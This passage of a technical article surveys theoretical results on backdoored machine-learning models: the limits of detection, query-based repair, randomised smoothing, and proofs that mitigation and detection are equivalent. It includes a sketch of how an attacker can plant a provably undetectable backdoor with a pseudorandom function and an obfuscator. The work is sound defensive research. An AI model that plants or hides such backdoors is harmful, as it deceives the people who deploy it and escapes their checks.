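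For a class with VC dimension $d$, Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with a probability of at most

$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor, and that a strategy exists which achieves this. Detection becomes reliable only when $\varepsilon$ is far smaller than $1/d$.

The strategy is to relearn the function without the backdoor. The defender draws a random sample of inputs, labels them with the function received, learns a new function from that sample alone and uses it to predict the suspect input's label. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and flags the input if the majority vote differs from the received function's output. A sample of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs has at most a one in five chance of including any input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so most of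 the new functions are learned from data that the backdoor did not affect.

The sample must also be much larger than $d$, or the fresh functions will be inaccurate. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the constants in the proof give an error rate of about 1.5%. With $\varepsilon = 1/d$, the method fails. The attacker can take $d$ inputs for which the class allows every labelling and flip the label of one. The labels of the others give no information about what the flipped label should be.

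This guarantee hardly applies to image classifiers. The VC dimension of neural networks grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so for a network with 11 million weights, $\varepsilon$ would have to be far below one in ten million. Real backdoors change a network's output on a much larger share of clean inputs. Gu and colleagues' network lost more than five points of accuracy on clean speed limit signs, so it must differ from its clean counterpart on at least 5% of them. The game also draws the trigger from the ordinary inputs, which don't include stop signs with yellow squares on them.

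### What a fast defender can do

The best general strategy for the defender takes exponential time. But some classes are efficiently learnable, meaning a fast algorithm given random labelled examples can nearly always find a function that is wrong on only a small share of inputs. Christiano and colleagues show that every such class is also efficiently defendable, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Their proof uses the fast learner within the strategy above, which makes the strategy fast too.

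Defence can also be easier than learning, most clearly for decision trees, which put an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a final node with a label. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to count the questions used to classify the suspect input and flag the input if there were too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 final nodes and the backdoored tree differs from the original on fewer than one input in $2^{40}$, roughly a trillion. If the trigger passes through $a$ questions in the original and $b$ in the backdoored tree, the two trees disagree on every input that has the same answers to all those questions. That is at least one input in $2^{a+b}$, so $a+b$ must exceed 40 and one of the two paths must have more than 20 questions. Fewer than one random input in 1,000 follows a path that long in the original, because each final node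 at that depth receives less than a millionth of all inputs, so a path of more than 20 questions is strong evidence of a backdoor.

This check takes no longer than classifying the input once, and it examines how the tree reached its answer, which is what ARC hoped a mechanistic detector would do. Extending it to other functions is difficult. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of two logical formulas that disagree on only one input. When the backdoored formula runs on random data, each operation still receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight. A detector that checked each operation for rare events would therefore find nothing unusual, and detectors that look at one neuron at a time could miss a backdoor for the same reason.

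No fast defence exists for general programs under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, which uses a short secret key to assign labels that look random to anyone without the key. An obfuscator then rewrites the program so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker modifies the key so that it still produces every other label but reveals nothing about the label for $x^*$. The attacker then hard-codes the wrong label for $x^*$ into the program and obfuscates the result. The defender cannot tell that a label was hard-coded, because the original program looks the same after obfuscation as a version with the right label hard-coded. The defender also cannot tell that the label is wrong, because the right one would also look like a coin toss. An efficient defender can therefore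 do hardly better than guess whether the program has a backdoor.

The same theorem limits repair. If a fast procedure could work out the original label for $x^*$, the defender could compare it with the suspect program's label and win the game. So no fast repair works for all programs either. But the attacker in this game chooses the function that the defender is trying to protect. A defender has better prospects on a task such as classifying traffic signs, where the correct labels are not random and the attacker does not choose them.

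### Correcting answers without looking for errors

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) make that change in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. The attacker controls the model and may choose which input to attack, but cannot influence the true labels. They compare their approach to hand washing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s and 1990s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$, which means that it starts again from 0 after $n-1$, as a clock does. It gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user draws a random number $u$, has the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then has it add the two results:

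$$(x+u)+(y-u)=x+y.$$

With $n=100$, $x=20$, $y=30$ and $u=47$, the program computes 67 and 83, and their sum of 150 is 50 modulo 100, which is correct. The user never asked the program for $20+30$, so it doesn't matter if the program always gets that sum wrong.

If each of the three calls fails independently 15% of the time, all three are right with probability $0.85^3$, or about 61%. One run is therefore less reliable than a typical direct answer. But each run uses a new $u$, so the user can repeat the calculation and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong about 1% of the time with 101 runs, and less than 0.1% of the time with 201. These error rates apply even to sums that the program always gets wrong when asked directly.

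The example depends on the errors being scattered at random. An attacker who wanted to spoil $20+30$ could make the program fail on every sum that starts with 20. With $n=100$, those are only 1% of all sums, but the first of the three calls would fail for every $u$. To protect against a deliberate backdoor, each query must look like an ordinary random input, whichever input the attacker has targeted.

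### Guarantees when the labels have a known structure

Goldwasser and colleagues set a strict standard for removing a backdoor. The repaired model must be practically the same as a clean model chosen without the attacker's influence, whichever accurate model the defender starts from. The defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy on a modest number of labelled examples. The defender's only unchecked assumption is that the true labels follow a certain kind of pattern.

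The simplest pattern is a number that depends linearly on the input. To correct the model's output for a suspect input $x^*$, the defender takes these steps:

1. Draw a random line through $x^*$.
2. Pick two points on the line in such a way that each of them, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary input.
3. Query the model at both points and extend the straight line through its two answers back to $x^*$.
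4. Repeat this many times and take the median.

If the model returns 7 at a distance of 2 from $x^*$ and 9 at a distance of 4, the corrected value is 5. The backdoored model might return 100 at $x^*$, but the defender never uses that answer. An attacker who has corrupted only a few inputs will rarely have corrupted either of the two points, and taking the median over several runs discards the occasional bad result.

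The number of queries does not grow with the number of dimensions, whereas the number of examples needed to learn a linear function from scratch grows at least in proportion to it. However, small errors in the model's answers can grow on the way back to $x^*$, by a factor of up to $20n$ in $n$ dimensions under the guarantee. For a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, that factor would be about 61,000, and the attacker can steer the corrected answer anywhere within that margin. If the noise in the true labels is not malicious, a refined version uses labelled examples to estimate the attacker's bias and subtract it. Its errors grow somewhat more slowly, and its answers are right on average.

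The same method works for a polynomial of degree $k$, except that the defender queries $k+1$ points on the line and fits a curve through them. Errors can grow by a factor of about $(nk^2)^k$. For $k=2$ and the same small image, that factor is over a hundred million, ignoring constant factors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a defender trying to recover the true value from the model's outputs cannot avoid rapid error growth, because two polynomials can be nearly equal on almost all ordinary inputs and still differ widely at one point.

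These procedures are "local", meaning that they correct one answer at a time and leave the model as it was. Goldwasser and colleagues also have a "global" result that is closer to a patch, because it produces a complete new model. It applies to inputs that are lists of values, each $+1$ or $-1$, with all lists equally likely. Every function of such a list is a weighted sum of products of its entries, known as its Fourier expansion. The majority vote of three entries, for example, is

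$$\tfrac12 x_1+\tfrac12 x_2+\tfrac12 x_3-\tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3.$$

A function is Fourier-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least some minimum size $\tau$, which is 0.5 here. An attacker who can change only a few labels cannot move any weight far. For this $\tau$, the theorem requires the suspect model to be wrong on at most about 0.17% of inputs. Every weight then moves by at most 0.17, so weights of size 0.5 stay above 0.33 in size and zero weights stay below 0.17.

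The defender can therefore find the four important products by querying the suspect model with Goldreich and Levin's algorithm, which does not need to try every possible product. The list is the same whatever the attacker did. The defender then discards the suspect model and estimates the four weights from fresh labelled examples, so nothing the attacker chose affects the new model. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few entries are Fourier-heavy. For some of these, the procedure is much faster than any known way of learning the function from scratch. This matters because a defender who could easily retrain from scratch would not need the suspect model.

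### Why photographs get no such guarantee

Nobody has shown that photographs satisfy any of these conditions. A random grid of pixel values looks like television static, so even if a classifier is accurate on traffic signs, its outputs for such grids may be arbitrary. There is also no evidence that "stop sign" is close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of the pixels. To copy the addition trick, the owner would need to turn one photograph into several ordinary-looking ones whose labels together determine the label of the first. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether common real-world data has a structure that allows this.

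Repair through queries depends on structure in the labels. If the labels follow no pattern, each answer from the model is informative about only that one input. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a proof that repair through queries then saves nothing substantial over collecting labelled examples and training a new model.

Randomised smoothing may seem to avoid the problem, since it queries the model on noisy copies of the suspect photograph, which still resemble photographs. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues includes a guarantee for this method when the true function is smooth. Averaging the model's answers over nearby points then produces a function that is almost as accurate on average as the original model and gives nearly the same output for any two inputs that are close together compared with the noise.

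But a model can give two inputs the same answer and be wrong on both. Smoothing gives the right answer for $x^*$ only if the model is right on most of the inputs near $x^*$, and an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood with almost no effect on the model's overall accuracy. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a small cube with sides of 0.2 around the target takes up only $0.2^{10}$ of the volume, or about one part in ten million. The model could be wrong everywhere inside the small cube and no accuracy test would detect it. The line method avoids this because its queries are typical inputs, and an attacker who corrupted many of those would ruin the model's accuracy.

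Smoothing also requires the owner to know roughly how large a change the trigger makes, and an attacker who knows how much noise the owner adds can choose a larger trigger.

### A repair that works is also a detector

If somebody nevertheless finds a repair that works on photographs, the owner also has a way to detect triggered images. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for adversarial inputs to classifiers.

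In their set-up, a trainer publishes a model $f$ and may keep some information private. An attacker studies $f$ and sends back a batch of inputs. A defence by detection must flag the batch if $f$ gets too many of the inputs wrong. A defence by mitigation must either flag the batch or supply its own answers, nearly all of them correct. Neither defence may flag many ordinary batches. They prove that, for any classification task, one kind of defence exists exactly when the other does.

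To turn a mitigation into a detector, the defender compares the new answers with those of $f$ and flags the batch if they differ too often. This works because each input has only one right label, so a right new answer must differ from a wrong answer from $f$. On ordinary inputs, both answers are nearly always right, so they nearly always agree.

For example, suppose a batch has 1,000 images and the target error rate is 1%. On an ordinary batch, the proof allows $f$ and the mitigation up to 20 errors each, so their answers differ on at most 40 images, and the detector flags any batch with more differences than that. If $f$ gets more than 70 images wrong on some other batch and the detector doesn't flag it, the mitigation's answers must match $f$'s on more than 30 of those errors. A mitigation that works would rarely make so many mistakes.

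The same comparison works for single images and patched models. Suppose a patch changes the model's answer on 2% of clean images and 95% of triggered ones. An owner who keeps both versions and flags every disagreement has a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. If one image in 10,000 carries a trigger, then in a million images the detector catches 95 of the 100 triggered ones and raises about 20,000 false alarms, or about 210 for each triggered image caught. In the earlier example with equally rare triggers, the detector caught fewer triggered images and raised more than twice as many false alarms.

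The owner can often put limits on these rates from published accuracies. The two versions must disagree on a triggered image whenever the repaired answer is right and the original is wrong. On clean images, they disagree at a rate of at least the difference between the two accuracies and at most the sum of the two error rates. After Februus repainted the most influential region of each image, the network correctly labeled 90.08% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, all of which had fooled it before. Comparing the labels before and after repainting would therefore catch at least 90% of them. Clean accuracy fell from 90.79% to 90.18%, so the false alarm rate would be between 0.6% and 19%.

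A detector that flags disagreements between the original and patched classifiers only needs the patch to change the answers on triggered inputs, not correct them. If a patch changed every triggered "speed limit" to "warning sign", the owner could detect the triggered inputs even though every new answer was still wrong. Repairing a classifier's answers is therefore at least as hard as detecting triggered inputs. If the repaired answers are trustworthy, the car can use them without an alarm, but the disagreements are still a coarse signal that somebody may be attacking the system.

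This is consistent with the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable. The original and repaired models agree on ordinary images, so comparing them reveals such a backdoor only when a triggered image arrives. It is also consistent with removing backdoors "without detection", because the line method produces a corrected value without searching for a trigger. Anyone can then compare that value with the model's own answer.

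Gluch and Goldwasser assume in their general theorem that the trainer is honest, and they point out that it is unclear whether the equivalence holds when the trainer may have planted a backdoor. The limits on disagreement given above hold regardless of who trained the model, because they follow from counting right and wrong answers.

### From a detector to the right answer

The other half of the equivalence is much less useful to the owner. Gluch and Goldwasser turn a detector into a mitigation by returning the original model's answers together with the detector's flag. This meets their definition because a mitigation may flag a batch instead of answering it correctly, but a car that receives a flag still has no reliable label for the sign.

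A reliable flag on a single image would be enough to recover its correct label only if there were two possible labels, because the correct label would then be the one the classifier didn't predict.

Florian Tramèr proved a stronger result in 2022 for adversarial changes of limited size. Suppose a detector accepts clean images and rejects every image changed by up to $\varepsilon$ that the classifier mislabels. Tramèr showed how to use it to build a classifier that gives the right label despite any change up to size $\varepsilon/2$. The new classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of its input for one that the detector accepts, and returns the original classifier's label for it. The search always succeeds, because the unaltered image is within that distance. Any image it finds is at most $\varepsilon$ from the unaltered one, so if its label were wrong, the detector would have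 rejected it.

The size of a change could be measured by the number of pixels that differ. A perfect detector for stickers of up to 100 pixels would then yield a classifier that reads signs correctly under stickers of up to 50. But this classifier would have to search through every possible way of changing 50 pixels, which no computer could do. Gluch and Goldwasser contrast this inefficiency with their own conversion, which is fast and needs no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr's result is mainly useful for checking claims about detectors. If a detector appears to catch far larger changes than any known classifier can withstand, its evaluation probably missed some attacks.

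### When more than one answer is right

The disagreement detector fails for models that generate text or images, because two different outputs can both be right. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that mitigation and detection are not equivalent for such models. They construct a task in which questions have levels of difficulty, and a valid answer to a question at level $k$ is any item at level $k+\sqrt{k}$ or above. Every valid answer is also a harder question. A model trained on $K$ examples can answer questions up to roughly level $K$.

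The attacker feeds the model its own answers until it reaches a question the model cannot answer, then encrypts that question. Ordinary questions in this task are often encrypted too, so no efficient detector can pick out the hard one. But the defender can hold back about $\sqrt{K}$ fresh examples, where $K$ is the number of training examples, and use them to train a slightly stronger model that the attacker never sees. The defender then answers with that model. For 10,000 training examples, the defender needs on the order of 100 more. The proof relies on several advanced cryptographic tools, and the task would not arise in practice.

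The underlying difficulty is common, though. A captioning model might describe the same photograph as "a stop sign at a junction" or "a red sign beside a road", so an owner who compared captions from the original and patched models word for word would flag almost every clean image.
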